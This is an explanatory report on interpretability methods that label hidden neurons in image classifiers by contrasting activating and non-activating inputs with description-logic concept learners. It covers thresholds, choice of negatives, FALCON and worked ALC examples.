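# Explaining neurons by contrasting the inputs that activate them with the inputs that do not

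## Neurons, concepts and the idea of contrasting inputs

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. One of its methods explains a neuron, a single unit of the network, by comparing the inputs that activate it with the inputs that do not. A program called a concept learner receives both sets and searches for a description that fits the activating inputs and excludes the others. If photographs of bedrooms activate a neuron and photographs of streets do not, the description might be "contains a bed". Researchers call this description the neuron's label, treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new inputs. They can make the same comparison for a neuron group, which is two or more neurons examined together. Most published experiments with logic-based concept learners study image classifiers, networks that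 sort pictures into categories, so most examples below involve images.

### Neurons, activations and layers

A neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. Course notes from the University of British Columbia give the rule as

neuron(x) = α(w · x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, w is a list of weights (one for each input), b is a constant known as the bias, and α is an activation function. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, sums the products, adds the bias and applies α to the total. A common choice for α is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input.

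A neuron with three inputs might have weights of 0.5, −1 and 2 and a bias of −1.5. For the inputs 4, 1 and 1, the total is 2 − 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the activation is 1.5. For the inputs 1, 3 and 1, the total is 0.5 − 3 + 2 − 1.5 = −2, which ReLU changes to 0. Training sets the weights and bias, which then stay fixed, so any difference between the two activations must come from the inputs. This is why comparing inputs can reveal something about the neuron.

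A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each layer passes its activations to the next as inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training data specify the right output for each input, but not what any hidden neuron should respond to. If a hidden neuron comes to stand for something, that is a by-product of training, and someone has to discover it afterwards.

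In a dense (or fully connected) layer, every neuron receives all the activations of the layer before it. A single neuron connected to a whole colour image of 200 by 200 pixels therefore needs 200 × 200 × 3 = 120,000 weights, according to notes hosted by Stanford University. A convolutional layer needs fewer weights because each unit receives input from only a small part of the image, and copies of the unit with identical weights cover the rest. Together the copies produce a grid of numbers called the activation map. In an example from the computer vision course CS231n, the grid measures 28 by 28, so one set of weights produces 784 activations.

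Sorting inputs by a neuron's activation requires one number per input, but an activation map with 784 positions gives 784 numbers. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) treats each map as one neuron and averages its values. But a map with 0.1 at every position has the same average as a map with 9.8 at eight positions and zero elsewhere, although the second looks much more like a response to a particular object. Earlier work with logic-based learners avoided this problem by studying the last dense layer before the output, where each neuron already gives a single number.

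### Concepts and their extensions

A concept here is a property that an input either has or lacks, such as "contains a road". The inputs that have the property form the concept's extension. The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* describes a concept in two equivalent ways, as a subset of some larger set or as a function that returns true for members of that subset and false for everything else. Concept learning is the task of inferring the function from positive examples, which belong to the subset, and negative examples, which do not.

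Defining a concept by its extension lets us compare it with a neuron, since a neuron plus a threshold also picks out a set of inputs. But two descriptions can differ in meaning and still have the same extension. If every photograph in a collection that shows a bed also shows a pillow, and vice versa, then "contains a bed" and "contains a pillow" pick out the same photographs. Comparing activations within that collection can't show which description fits a neuron better, and telling the two apart would require a new photograph, such as one of a bed without a pillow.

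In the textbook's example, a learner has to work out on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his water sport, from three days on which he did and one on which he did not. The three good days were all sunny and warm, and the bad day was rainy and cold. Several descriptions fit all four examples, including "sunny days", "warm days" and "sunny, warm days with a strong wind". A learning procedure can at best guarantee that its answer fits the examples it received. Applying that answer to unseen cases requires an assumption that the chapter calls the inductive learning hypothesis, which says that a description that fits a sufficiently large set of examples well will also fit new ones well.

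### The method in three steps

The procedure for a single neuron is short.

1. Run a set of inputs, the probing dataset, through the trained network and record the neuron's activation for each.
2. Split the inputs. Those that activate the neuron strongly become the positive examples, and those that activate it weakly or not at all supply the negative examples.
3. Give both sets to a concept learner and ask for a description that separates them.

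Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on input x, and let t be a threshold. The positive examples P are the inputs with a(x) ≥ t, and the negative examples N are the inputs with a(x) < t. The learner searches for a description whose extension E contains all of P and none of N. Such a description rarely exists for a real neuron, so learners usually choose the description that classifies the most examples correctly.

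Pascal Hitzler, a computer scientist at Kansas State University, showed early results of this kind in a conference talk, *Explainable Deep Learning using Concept Induction* (Hitzler, 2022). He described a neuron in the last dense layer of an image classifier. Of 1,370 test images, 612 activated it, and the highest activation was about 12.63. With the threshold at 6, a little under half the maximum, 149 images served as positive examples, and 150 images from below the threshold served as negative ones. The concept learner's best description was "Bed", with table, lamp, night table, cushion, pillow and headboard further down its list.

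The list is informative, but it also shows the ambiguity described above. Most of these objects appear together in bedrooms, so we cannot tell from the ranking alone whether the neuron responds to beds, soft furnishings or the overall look of a bedroom.

The concept learner in this experiment worked from lists of the objects that people had marked in each photograph, together with background knowledge in the form of a class hierarchy. It did not process the pixels, so a property missing from both the lists and the hierarchy could not appear in any label, however strongly the neuron responded to it. In their 2026 study, Dalal and colleagues used 338 measured properties, such as texture and edge strength, instead of objects to describe small patches of agricultural images, so their descriptions concern how a patch looks rather than what it depicts.

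### From rule extraction to hidden neurons

Researchers have tried to describe neural networks' behaviour in readable statements since at least the late 1980s, and the early attempts produced if-then rules. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik extracted rules directly from the weights. They assumed that each unit is either on (close to 1) or off (close to 0), so it can be treated as a rule that is true or false. In one of their examples, a unit switches on when its weighted inputs add up to more than 10.9. Three incoming links, from A, C and F, have weights of about 6.1, and four others have weights of about 1.1. One strong link plus all four weak ones reaches only 10.5, while two strong links reach 12.2. The weak links therefore never affect whether the unit switches on, and it can be written as "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then on".

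In most networks, checking every combination of links is impossible in practice because the number of combinations grows too fast, and Towell and Shavlik restricted their method to networks built from a set of rules. In 1994, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* addressed ordinary networks by analysing the relation between input and output for the network as a whole. His test case was a network with five hidden units that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. The extracted rules specify which joint angles are safe and which would drive the arm into the table. The first ten rules covered 30.2 percent of the input space, the first thousand 61.6 percent, and ten thousand only 84.4 percent. Thrun doubted that compact rule sets exist for arbitrary networks. He also remarked that single hidden units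 typically do not stand for clear logical entities when a network spreads its information over many of them. The same difficulty arises today in the study of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

By 1995 there was enough of this work for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to review it as a field in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. The extracted rules were mostly propositional, meaning that they combined true-or-false statements and could not express that one class of things includes another. This partly explains why the rule sets were so large, since a rule set that has no term for "tree" must treat each species separately.

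Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, proposed background knowledge as the remedy. In their example, two rules describe a network's behaviour, "if oak and q, then r" and "if maple and q, then r". Suppose q stands for "bench" and r for the output "park". Given the background knowledge that every oak and every maple is a tree, the two rules can be combined into one, "if tree and bench, then park". With thirty species, one rule would replace thirty. The single rule is also closer to what a person would say.

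The shorter rule is not always faithful to the network. If the inputs also include birches, and the network does not answer "park" for a birch and a bench, the rule about trees is false of this network, though it is just as readable. *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge* (Labaf, Hitzler and Evans, 2017) excludes such cases by definition, because a simplified rule set counts as a solution only if it gives the same outputs as the original for every possible input. Concept learners that work from a sample of images have no such guarantee. The example here is adapted from the 2017 paper, which uses apples, bananas and fruit.

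Labaf and colleagues also proved that if switching on more inputs never switches an output off, a network has exactly one rule set without redundant parts. With background knowledge, there may be many such rule sets, even when the simplification is exact. If a rule has n conditions and the background knowledge offers two broader terms for each, there are 2ⁿ equally correct ways to write the rule, or 1,024 for ten conditions. A learner's description of a neuron may therefore be one of many that fit equally well, and which one a researcher sees depends partly on how the learner selects among them.

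In 2017, Sarker and colleagues explained a classifier's output rather than its interior. They used pictures from one category as positive examples and pictures from another as negative ones, in small trials the first of which used six photographs of warehouses. They wrote that they would next apply the approach to sets of hidden neurons. This required little change to the method, since the examples now had to be divided by a neuron's activation instead of by the network's categories. Hitzler presented early results in a 2022 talk, and Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) presented the method in full in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*. Concept induction means concept learning in a description logic, a formal language for building classes out of other classes.

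### Correlation, detection and use

The method is attractive because it might let people see what a network has picked up from its input. Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2023) argue that accuracy statistics are not enough for many applications, and that researchers need to understand what happens in the hidden layers. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues hope to learn what a network has "internally detected as relevant on the input", a phrase that combines claims that need different evidence.

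The weakest claim is that a neuron's activation correlates with a concept, meaning that on some set of inputs the neuron is active more often, or more strongly, when the concept is present than when it is absent. The three steps are designed to find such correlations, and a test on new images can confirm them. In their 2026 study, Dalal and colleagues tested 48,013 pairs of a neuron and an image feature on held-out patches from the same datasets, and 13,164 of the pairs (27.4 percent) passed.

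A neuron detects a concept only if its activation depends on the concept itself and not on something that tends to accompany it. Dalal and colleagues cite an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs. If a neuron in that classifier responded to the watermark, its activation would correlate with horses in the classifier's own image collection, and a concept learner whose annotations list animals but no watermarks would label it "horse". More photographs from the same source would only reinforce the mistake. To expose it, a researcher needs photographs of horses without the watermark and photographs that have the watermark but no horse.

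The claim that a network uses a concept means that the neuron detecting it affects the network's output. The three-input neuron computed above had an activation of 1.5. If the next layer multiplies that by a weight of zero, the neuron has no effect on the output, however reliably it detects something. Researchers can test for use by changing the activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and checking whether the output changes. Even if the network does use a neuron, the neuron's label may be wrong. The horse classifier might depend heavily on its watermark neuron, and a researcher who trusted the label "horse" would wrongly conclude that the network was responding to the animal.

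The 2026 study did not intervene on any neurons, but it includes a comparison that bears on whether networks use the neurons it labelled. Earlier work had measured how well the same kinds of classifier could name the category of an agricultural image from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, mostly background. Success well above chance means that a network can exploit context. Dalal and colleagues found that the rate of confirmed associations did not rise with this dependence on context, though one might expect it to if labelled neurons were a good guide to what networks exploit. The highest rate, 40.5 percent, came from a sugarcane dataset with moderate dependence on context, and the lowest, 19.2 percent, from a cassava dataset with high dependence. Five datasets are few, and they differ in much besides context, so the result does not prove that the networks did not use the labelled neurons, but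 it does make the number of labelled neurons a poor measure of how much a network relies on what the labels describe.

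## Dividing inputs into positives and negatives

A concept learner needs a set of positive inputs and a set of negative inputs, but a neuron produces only a number for each input. A researcher therefore has to decide which activations count as high, which count as low, and what to do with the inputs in between. These decisions can change the label even when the neuron, the images and the learner stay the same.

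An invented example shows how. Twelve photographs produce the following activations in one neuron, and annotators have listed the main objects in each photograph.

| Image | Activation | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | boat, sail, sand |
| 2 | 9.2 | boat, sail, water |
| 3 | 8.4 | boat, water |
| 4 | 6.1 | sail, water |
| 5 | 4.8 | mountain, water |
| 6 | 3.5 | bridge, water |
| 7 | 1.8 | boat, oar, water |
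| 8 | 1.2 | boat, pier, water |
| 9 | 0.6 | boat, net, water |
| 10 | 0 | bed, lamp |
| 11 | 0 | car, road |
| 12 | 0 | chair, table |

Images 1 to 3 show sailing boats, though the annotators didn't list the sail in image 3. Image 4 shows a windsurfer, and images 7 to 9 show boats without sails. A description's coverage is the share of all examples, positive and negative, that it classifies correctly. Suppose the learner may use only one object as its description and picks the object with the highest coverage.

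| Positives | Negatives | "water" | "boat" | "sail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 0 (images 1–9) | Activation of 0 (images 10–12) | **11/12** | 9/12 | 6/12 |
| At least 80% of the maximum (images 1–3) | Activation of 0 (images 10–12) | 5/6 | **6/6** | 5/6 |
| At least 80% of the maximum (images 1–3) | Other boats (images 7–9) | 2/6 | 3/6 | **5/6** |

Raising the threshold for the positives changes the label from "water" to "boat". Keeping those positives but replacing the indoor and street scenes in the negatives with pictures of other boats changes the label to "sail". All three labels could be wrong. A neuron that responds to pale triangles, which the annotators didn't list, might produce the same activations, because sails, snowy peaks and bridge cables can all look like pale triangles.

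### Where to draw the line

The most inclusive rule counts every input with an activation above zero as positive. It suits neurons with a ReLU, since many of their activations are exactly zero, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But an input with an activation of 0.6 then counts as much as one with an activation of 10. In the example, lakes and bridges count as much as sailing boats, so the label has to fit all three, and only "water" comes close.

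Weak activations may also carry little information about what is in the picture. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the non-zero activations of each neuron in an image classifier into five ranges and searched for a description of each range. In the lowest range, 93 percent of the neurons they sampled received a "default label" such as "black or blue or grey", the kind of label that the same procedure produces for an untrained network. The figure was 37 percent in the next range up and at most 1 percent in the three highest. In a network whose neurons can output negative numbers, the default labels clustered around zero instead, and they made up only 5 percent of the labels in the most negative range. For such neurons, a strongly negative activation can be as specific as a strongly positive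 one, and a rule that counts it as "not active" loses that information.

A stricter rule leaves out inputs with intermediate activations. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) counts an image as positive if it reaches at least 80 percent of a neuron's maximum activation, and as negative if it reaches at most 20 percent. One neuron had a maximum of 10.90, so images at 8.72 or more were positive and images at 2.18 or less were negative.

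The gap keeps borderline images away from the learner, but it also excludes evidence. The windsurfer in image 4 has a sail and no boat, so it counts against "boat", but its activation of 6.1 puts it in the unused middle. If the threshold were half the maximum, as it nearly was in Hitzler's 2022 talk, the windsurfer would join the positives. With images 10 to 12 as negatives, "water", "boat" and "sail" would then each classify six of the seven examples correctly, and the learner would have no reason to prefer one over the others.

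A threshold set as a percentage of the maximum also depends on a single input. If image 1 had produced an activation of 20 instead of 10, with the other eleven unchanged, the cut-offs would double to 16 and 4. Images 2 and 3 would drop out of the positives, leaving only image 1, and image 6 would become a negative. "Sail" would classify all eight remaining examples correctly, but so would "sand", because we can't tell from one positive image which of its objects matters.

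Ranking the activations avoids this because the size of an extreme value doesn't affect which inputs are in the top group. In the twelve-image example, the top quarter is images 1 to 3 whether image 1 has an activation of 10 or 20. Network Dissection, an earlier method that matches neurons with annotated image regions, uses the top 0.5 percent of a neuron's activations across all positions in all images. La Rosa and colleagues note that later work of this kind kept the convention.

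The drawback is that every neuron gets the same share of positives, whatever it responds to. If a neuron is active exactly where an image shows sky, and sky fills 10 percent of all positions in the dataset, the top 0.5 percent contains only a twentieth of the sky. The rest falls below the threshold, so a perfect sky detector looks like a poor one. A neuron that responds to nothing in particular also gets 0.5 percent positives, and the learner still returns a label for it.

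La Rosa and colleagues argue that the top 0.5 percent of activations gives only a partial view of a neuron, so they used several activation ranges. They set the boundaries with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby numbers together. One neuron's labels described streets in more specific settings as activation increased. Another neuron's labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks, which a single threshold at the top would have missed. The drawbacks are that a neuron can have up to five labels and that the boundaries depend on the clustering algorithm. Using more than five ranges mostly repeated the same labels.

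When activations are divided into ranges, strong activations can count against a label. La Rosa and colleagues score a label by intersection over union (IoU), the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union. If images 7 to 9 form a range, the best label for them is "boat", but its IoU is only 3/6 because the three sailing boats lie outside the range. For images 4 to 6, the best label is "water", at 3/8. "Boat" and "sail" tie for images 1 to 3. A reader who saw only the label "boat" for the lowest range could easily conclude that the neuron detects boats, even though these boats barely activate it.

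### Easy and close negatives

A negative example can only count against descriptions that fit it. The bedroom in image 10 contains no water, boat or sail, so it counts against none of the three candidates. The rowing boat in image 7 counts against "water" and "boat" but not "sail". When the negatives have nothing in common with the positives, a broad description does well because it fits every positive, including those where the more specific object is hidden or missing from the annotations. Negatives that resemble the positives count against descriptions that fit both sets, which favours narrower descriptions.

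Easy negatives do no harm by themselves, but a label becomes broader when the negatives include no lookalikes. With all six weak images as negatives, "sail" classifies eight of nine examples correctly and "boat" six, so adding the bedroom, the street and the table to the other boats still leaves "sail" ahead.

Using all the remaining inputs, or all the weak ones, as negatives makes it more likely that they include some lookalikes, but it also creates an imbalance. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a label for an object that appears in none of the images has a coverage of 99 percent. High coverage is therefore weak evidence for a label. In the 2023 experiment, the best label of every active neuron had a coverage above 96 percent, even though some of these labels later failed on new images.

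A sample of the negatives is easier to process than the full set. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) gave their logic-based learner all the images that activated a neuron weakly. When they asked the language model GPT-4 to name the difference between the positives and negatives, the object lists for so many images were too long, so they kept one negative image per scene category. This guarantees variety, but ten categories give at most ten negatives. If a neuron responds to something found in only some streets, the negatives may include only one street for comparison.

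Taking the very weakest inputs raises a different problem, because they can be uninformative. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in the visual cortex of macaques from the 15 most and 15 least activating of 1.2 million images, using a network trained to predict each neuron's response. The weakest images are informative only if the neuron has some activity at rest that an image can suppress, so the paper describes the weak end for only 166 of the 205 neurons in one brain area. Artificial neurons with a ReLU have a similar limit, because many inputs tie at exactly zero. Choosing 15 of them amounts to choosing at random, unless the researcher ranks them by their values before the ReLU.

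Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, looked for lookalikes on purpose. Their method, FALCON, describes single entries in the list of activations that a network's final layer produces for an image. It collects the images with a high activation, crops each to the part that contributes most, finds matching captions in a large collection and scores the words in them. It then searches for images that resemble the positives in every respect except the one under study. Let h(x) be the list of activations for image x, scaled to length 1, and let i be the entry to explain. Let m be the average list of the positives with entry i left out. An image is a negative if

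hᵢ(x) < ε and h₋ᵢ(x) · m ≥ 0.7,

where h₋ᵢ(x) is the image's own list without entry i, and ε is the average of entry i over all images. So the activation in question has to be below average while the others, taken together, point in nearly the same direction as they do for the positives. FALCON extracts words from these images too and deletes them from the label.

In one example, the positives show komondors, large white dogs with a coat like a mop. The highest-scoring words were "white" and "dog", followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The negatives also included white dogs, so "white" and "dog" were removed, leaving the other four. Using only the top-scoring word would have led to the explanation that this entry detects white things. Another entry responded to vehicles, and after the comparison with similar vans, the remaining words were "ambulance" and "side".

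FALCON deletes "dog" even though all the positives are dogs, because the label covers only what distinguishes them from their nearest neighbours. FALCON also relies on the network's own activations to choose those neighbours. If another entry also responds to corded coats, an image could score low on entry i, match the positives on every other entry and still show a komondor. FALCON would then delete the right word. Suitable negatives may also not exist. In one published example, no image met both conditions.

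FALCON also needs enough positives. Kalibhat and colleagues explained only entries with more than ten images above a high threshold, roughly 20 percent of the total. The evaluation study *CoSy* (2024) compared FALCON with other methods on an 18-layer image classifier, where FALCON could be applied only to layers 2 to 4.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence that contrast helps. In *From Activation to Intervention*, they studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The hope is that each number (a "feature") has a clearer meaning than a neuron. They showed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Terra some images that strongly activate a feature, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. The two new images were always very similar overall. In one of the two conditions they compared, the model also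 saw images that activate the feature least.

Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of four datasets and two networks. The largest gains were on bird photographs, from 66.3 to 73.0 percent with one network and from 61.0 to 67.9 percent with the other, where guessing would give 50 percent. Using both kinds of image also helped with written descriptions, which matter more for labelling. In a smaller test on birds, 67.3 percent of answers were correct with descriptions based on both kinds, compared with 62.9 percent with descriptions based on the strong images alone.

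Gu and colleagues did not compare easy negatives with close ones, but the differences between their datasets offer some evidence. In a collection of bird photographs, even the images with the lowest activations show birds, so the negatives are fairly close without any special selection. ImageNet covers a thousand varied categories, and the gains there were only 2.2 and 1.7 points. We would expect this if close negatives are more informative, but it is not conclusive, because accuracy on ImageNet was higher to begin with and left less room to improve.

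Contrast did not remove all ambiguity either. Comparing images that activated one feature strongly with images that activated it weakly did not settle whether the feature represented pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or birds in flight. Pale tail feathers stood out as the best reading only after the researchers changed the feature's activation and turned the result back into an image, in which the tail became whiter.

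### Training data or a separate probing dataset

The positives and negatives can come from the network's training data or from another dataset. Training images show what the network could have learned, but they also contain accidental patterns, such as the watermarks on the horse photographs. A network may also respond unusually strongly to images it was trained on, which would raise any threshold based on the maximum activation.

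Most researchers probe the network with images from the same source as its training data that were not used to train it. Kalibhat and colleagues used ImageNet's validation set. Dalal and colleagues used images from ADE20K, an annotated collection of scenes that also supplied their training images. Researchers who use logic-based learners often choose a dataset mainly for its annotations.

A different probing dataset can change both the examples and the vocabulary of labels. When La Rosa and colleagues used ADE20K, most of the single-concept labels named whole scenes. They also tried the Pascal dataset, which has annotations only for colours, objects and parts, so no neuron could be labelled with a scene. They found broadly similar differences between the methods on both datasets, but accept that the specific labels depend on the dataset.

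Thresholds also depend on the collection, because an activation is "high" only by comparison with those of the other inputs. Without the sailing boats (images 1 to 3), the maximum in the twelve-image collection would be 6.1 and the 80 percent cut-off about 4.9. The windsurfer, previously in the unused middle, would then be the only positive.

### Whole inputs, regions and tokens

So far each example has been a whole photograph. That is the natural unit for a neuron in a dense layer, but it means any object in the photograph could be the label. In a convolutional layer, individual positions in the activation map can be the examples instead. The positive positions in image 2 might cover the sail, while the hull and the water around it provide negatives from the same photograph, in the same light. These negatives would be evidence against the labels "boat" and "water", even without pictures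 of rowing boats.

The choice of threshold also matters when the positives are regions. La Rosa and colleagues observed that weaker activations tend to lie around the object with the strongest activations. Lowering the threshold therefore extends the positive region from the object into its surroundings, and the label may shift, for example, from "sail" towards "sea".

Kalibhat and colleagues crop their positives but not their negatives. Cropping removes much of the background before it can add words to the label, while anything in a whole negative image can add to the list of words to delete. The final label is therefore short, but it may lose a correct word if the object happens to appear somewhere in a negative image.

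In a language model, the equivalent of a region is a token (a word or part of a word), and a neuron has an activation for each one. Suppose a neuron is highly active on "bank" in "the river bank flooded". If the examples are whole sentences, the label could concern rivers, floods or banks, but if they are tokens, "river" and "flooded" become negatives and "bank" stands out. To show whether the neuron responds to the word or to its meaning, the negatives also need a sentence such as "the bank raised its rates", which plays the same part as the rowing boat among the photographs. The activation on a token can also depend on the words before it, so each example has to include its context. The studies by Gu, Kalibhat and La Rosa all used images, so they do not show how much close negatives would improve labels for language models.

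### Tests of other cut-offs

Dalal and colleagues call their 80 and 20 percent cut-offs "ad hoc". In an appendix to the 2023 paper they report earlier trials with four other divisions:

- at least 50 percent of the maximum against everything below 50 percent;
- at least 50 percent against exactly zero;
- anything above zero against exactly zero;
- at least 80 percent against everything below 80 percent.

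For each division, they ran the concept learner, combined its 50 best descriptions into one label per neuron, and measured how many images found with that label activated the neuron. They concluded there was "little difference between the cases". Under all four divisions, the same 19 of 54 neurons met their criterion that at least 80 percent of the images activate the neuron.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because the cut-offs could make much visible difference for only nine of the 54 neurons. Of the others, 19 scored above 87 percent in every case and 26 scored below 8 percent in every case. The cut-offs did affect some of the nine. Neuron 55 scored 53.81 percent when the positives were images above half the maximum and the negatives were the rest, but 33.55 percent when the line was at 80 percent. With the same change, neuron 5 rose from 35.01 to 45.17 percent. Combining 50 descriptions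 could also hide a change in the best one, which the main study used as the label.

The network was a poor classifier because its training was incomplete. Dalal and colleagues also warn that the trials were exploratory. None of the four divisions was the 80/20 rule they later used, and none selected negatives for resembling the positives. In the 2026 article, Dalal and colleagues call the 80/20 rule their "best guess", meant to give positives that clearly show the concept and negatives with little or no activation. When a reviewer asked for a specific rationale, they replied that the choice was heuristic.

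## Learning a logical description from examples and background knowledge

In the boat example, the learner's description could name only one object. Logic-based learners can also combine classes, as in "contains a vehicle that is not a car", and use broader classes that the annotators did not write down. This requires a language for descriptions and a collection of facts about the images, and description logic provides both. It is a family of formal languages that also underlies OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web.

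### The description logic ALC

Researchers often treat ALC, short for "attributive language with complement", as the typical small description logic. It has names for individuals, classes and relations. Individuals are single things, such as a photograph p1 or a road in it, road1. Classes are sets of individuals, such as Road. Relations, which logicians call roles, connect pairs of individuals, so contains(p1, road1) means that the photograph contains that road. Class expressions combine these names as follows, where C and D are any class expressions and r is a relation.

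| Symbols | In words | Members |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ and ⊥ | anything, nothing | every individual, no individual |
| ¬C | not C | individuals outside C |
| C ⊓ D | C and D | individuals in both |
| C ⊔ D | C or D | individuals in at least one |
| ∃r.C | r some C | individuals that r links to at least one member of C |
| ∀r.C | r only C | individuals that r links to nothing outside C |

The position of "and" changes the meaning of a description. ∃contains.(Red ⊓ Car) describes photographs with a red car, while ∃contains.Red ⊓ ∃contains.Car also fits a photograph with a red door and a blue car. Published neuron labels sometimes ignore this distinction. For example, "mountain ⊓ bush" strictly describes a single thing that is both a mountain and a bush, but the intended meaning is a picture that contains one of each. ∀contains.Furniture means that a photograph contains only furniture, so a photograph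 with no objects at all also satisfies it.

A knowledge base K holds facts about individuals, such as Oak(oak1), and general statements, such as Oak ⊑ Tree, which means that every oak is a tree. K entails E(a), written K ⊨ E(a), if the individual a belongs to E in every situation compatible with K. If p1 contains oak1, then K entails that p1 contains a tree, even though the annotator wrote only "oak". Programs called reasoners derive these consequences.

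### The learning problem and coverage

Lehmann and Hitzler (2010), in *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators*, state the problem in these terms. Given a knowledge base K, positive examples P and negative examples N, find a class expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N.

The second condition requires only that K does not entail that n belongs to E, which is weaker than requiring K to entail that n lies outside E. So if an annotator overlooked a road in a negative photograph, "contains a road" still counts as excluding that photograph.

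Learners rank imperfect expressions by coverage, for which Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the formula

coverage(E) = (|{p ∈ P : K ⊨ E(p)}| + |{n ∈ N : K ⊭ E(n)}|) / |P ∪ N|.

The numerator is the number of positives that E includes plus the number of negatives that it excludes, so a large surplus of negatives can inflate it, as in the earlier example with 990 negatives.

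### Six photographs of warehouses

The first trial by Sarker and colleagues used three photographs of outdoor warehouses as positives and three of indoor warehouses as negatives, so it is small enough to check by hand. All six came from the ADE20K collection, which already sorts its pictures by scene, and they treated this sorting as if a network had produced it. Their knowledge base contained the following objects.

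| Image | Objects |
|---|---|
| p1 | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| p2 | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| p3 | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| n1 | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| n2 | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| n3 | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

For each entry, they created an individual, such as road1, assigned it to a class, and linked the photograph to it with "contains". The classes came from the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a general hierarchy of about 25,000 terms. Where SUMO had no class for an object, they added one.

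They then ran DL-Learner, a program that searches for class expressions, and it returned ten solutions. Five of them use words from the lists:

- ∃contains.Window
- ∃contains.Road
- ∃contains.Building
- ∀contains.¬Floor
- ∀contains.¬Ceiling

Windows, roads and buildings appear in all three positive lists and none of the negative ones, and the reverse is true of floors and ceilings. Each expression therefore classifies all six photographs correctly, for a coverage of 6/6. "Contains a door" gets 5/6 because p2 has no door. "Contains a box" gets 3/6 because n2 has a box and p2 and p3 do not.

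There are many more solutions than these ten. Joining any of the five expressions with "and" gives another perfect solution, as does joining them with "or", because every positive satisfies all five and every negative satisfies none. Even without mixing the two connectives, the five expressions produce 57 different solutions. All of these fit the data equally well, so the data provide no basis for choosing roads over windows.

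The other five solutions use the classes Transitway, LandTransitway, Roadway, LandArea and SelfConnectedObject, none of which an annotator wrote down. SelfConnectedObject is SUMO's class for objects that do not consist of separate pieces. Sarker and colleagues explain that Road falls under it in SUMO, so every positive contains a member of the class. But the solution excludes the negatives only if shelves, boxes, walls and floors do not fall under it, though most people would call a shelf a single connected object. A reader who takes the class name in its ordinary sense would misunderstand the solution, because it depends on where SUMO's builders put these classes.

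Another trial used eight warehouse photographs as positive examples and four workroom photographs as negative ones. One solution was ∀contains.(¬Furniture ⊓ ¬IndustrialSupply), or "contains neither furniture nor industrial supply". "Contains no furniture" was not enough, because the SUMO ontology does not class a shelf as furniture. A different ontology could have produced a different description of the same photographs.

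### Missing annotations

The solution "contains no floor" needs an assumption that is missing from the formal problem. K lists eight objects in p1 but does not state that there are no others. Under the standard open-world assumption, p1 might contain a ninth object that is a floor, so K does not entail ∀contains.¬Floor for p1. Lehmann and Hitzler describe the same difficulty with "has only male children", which a knowledge base does not entail for a parent just because every child it lists is male.

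DL-Learner can return such expressions only if it treats missing facts as false, which is called a closed-world reading. Its approximate reasoner does this by querying a full reasoner at the start, storing the answers and working from them afterwards. This is fast and makes "only" usable in descriptions, but "contains no floor" then means "has no floor in its annotations".

Missing annotations also affect expressions with "some", because a negative that contains the object is still excluded if the object isn't annotated. In a further trial, Sarker and colleagues used eight market scenes as positives and twelve warehouses and workrooms as negatives. DL-Learner returned ∃contains.SentientAgent, meaning roughly "contains a person". This expression separates the two lists perfectly, but it wrongly excludes a warehouse photograph of a man driving a forklift, because the photograph's annotations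 include neither "man" nor "person".

### When a separating expression exists

Missing facts also determine whether a solution exists. Suppose the background knowledge is only a class hierarchy and each image is linked only to its listed objects. Under the closed-world reading, two images whose lists contain the same kinds of object satisfy the same ALC expressions. If one is positive and the other negative, no ALC expression can separate the positive images from the negative ones.

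If no positive matches a negative in this way, a solution always exists. For each positive p and negative n, choose a statement D(p,n) that is true of p and false of n, such as "contains a truck" or "contains no shelf". Join all the statements for one positive with "and", then join the results for the different positives with "or":

E = ⨆ₚ ⨅ₙ D(p,n).

Every positive satisfies its own part of this expression, and every negative fails at least one statement in each part.

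Under the standard open-world rules, expressions cannot include "contains no X", so the condition for separating the positives from the negatives is stricter. A separating expression exists only if no negative contains everything that some positive contains, where an image containing an oak also counts as containing a tree. If a positive contains a bed and a lamp, and a negative contains a bed, a lamp and a chair, then everything K entails about the first image, it also entails about the second. Under closed-world rules, "contains no chair" would separate them.

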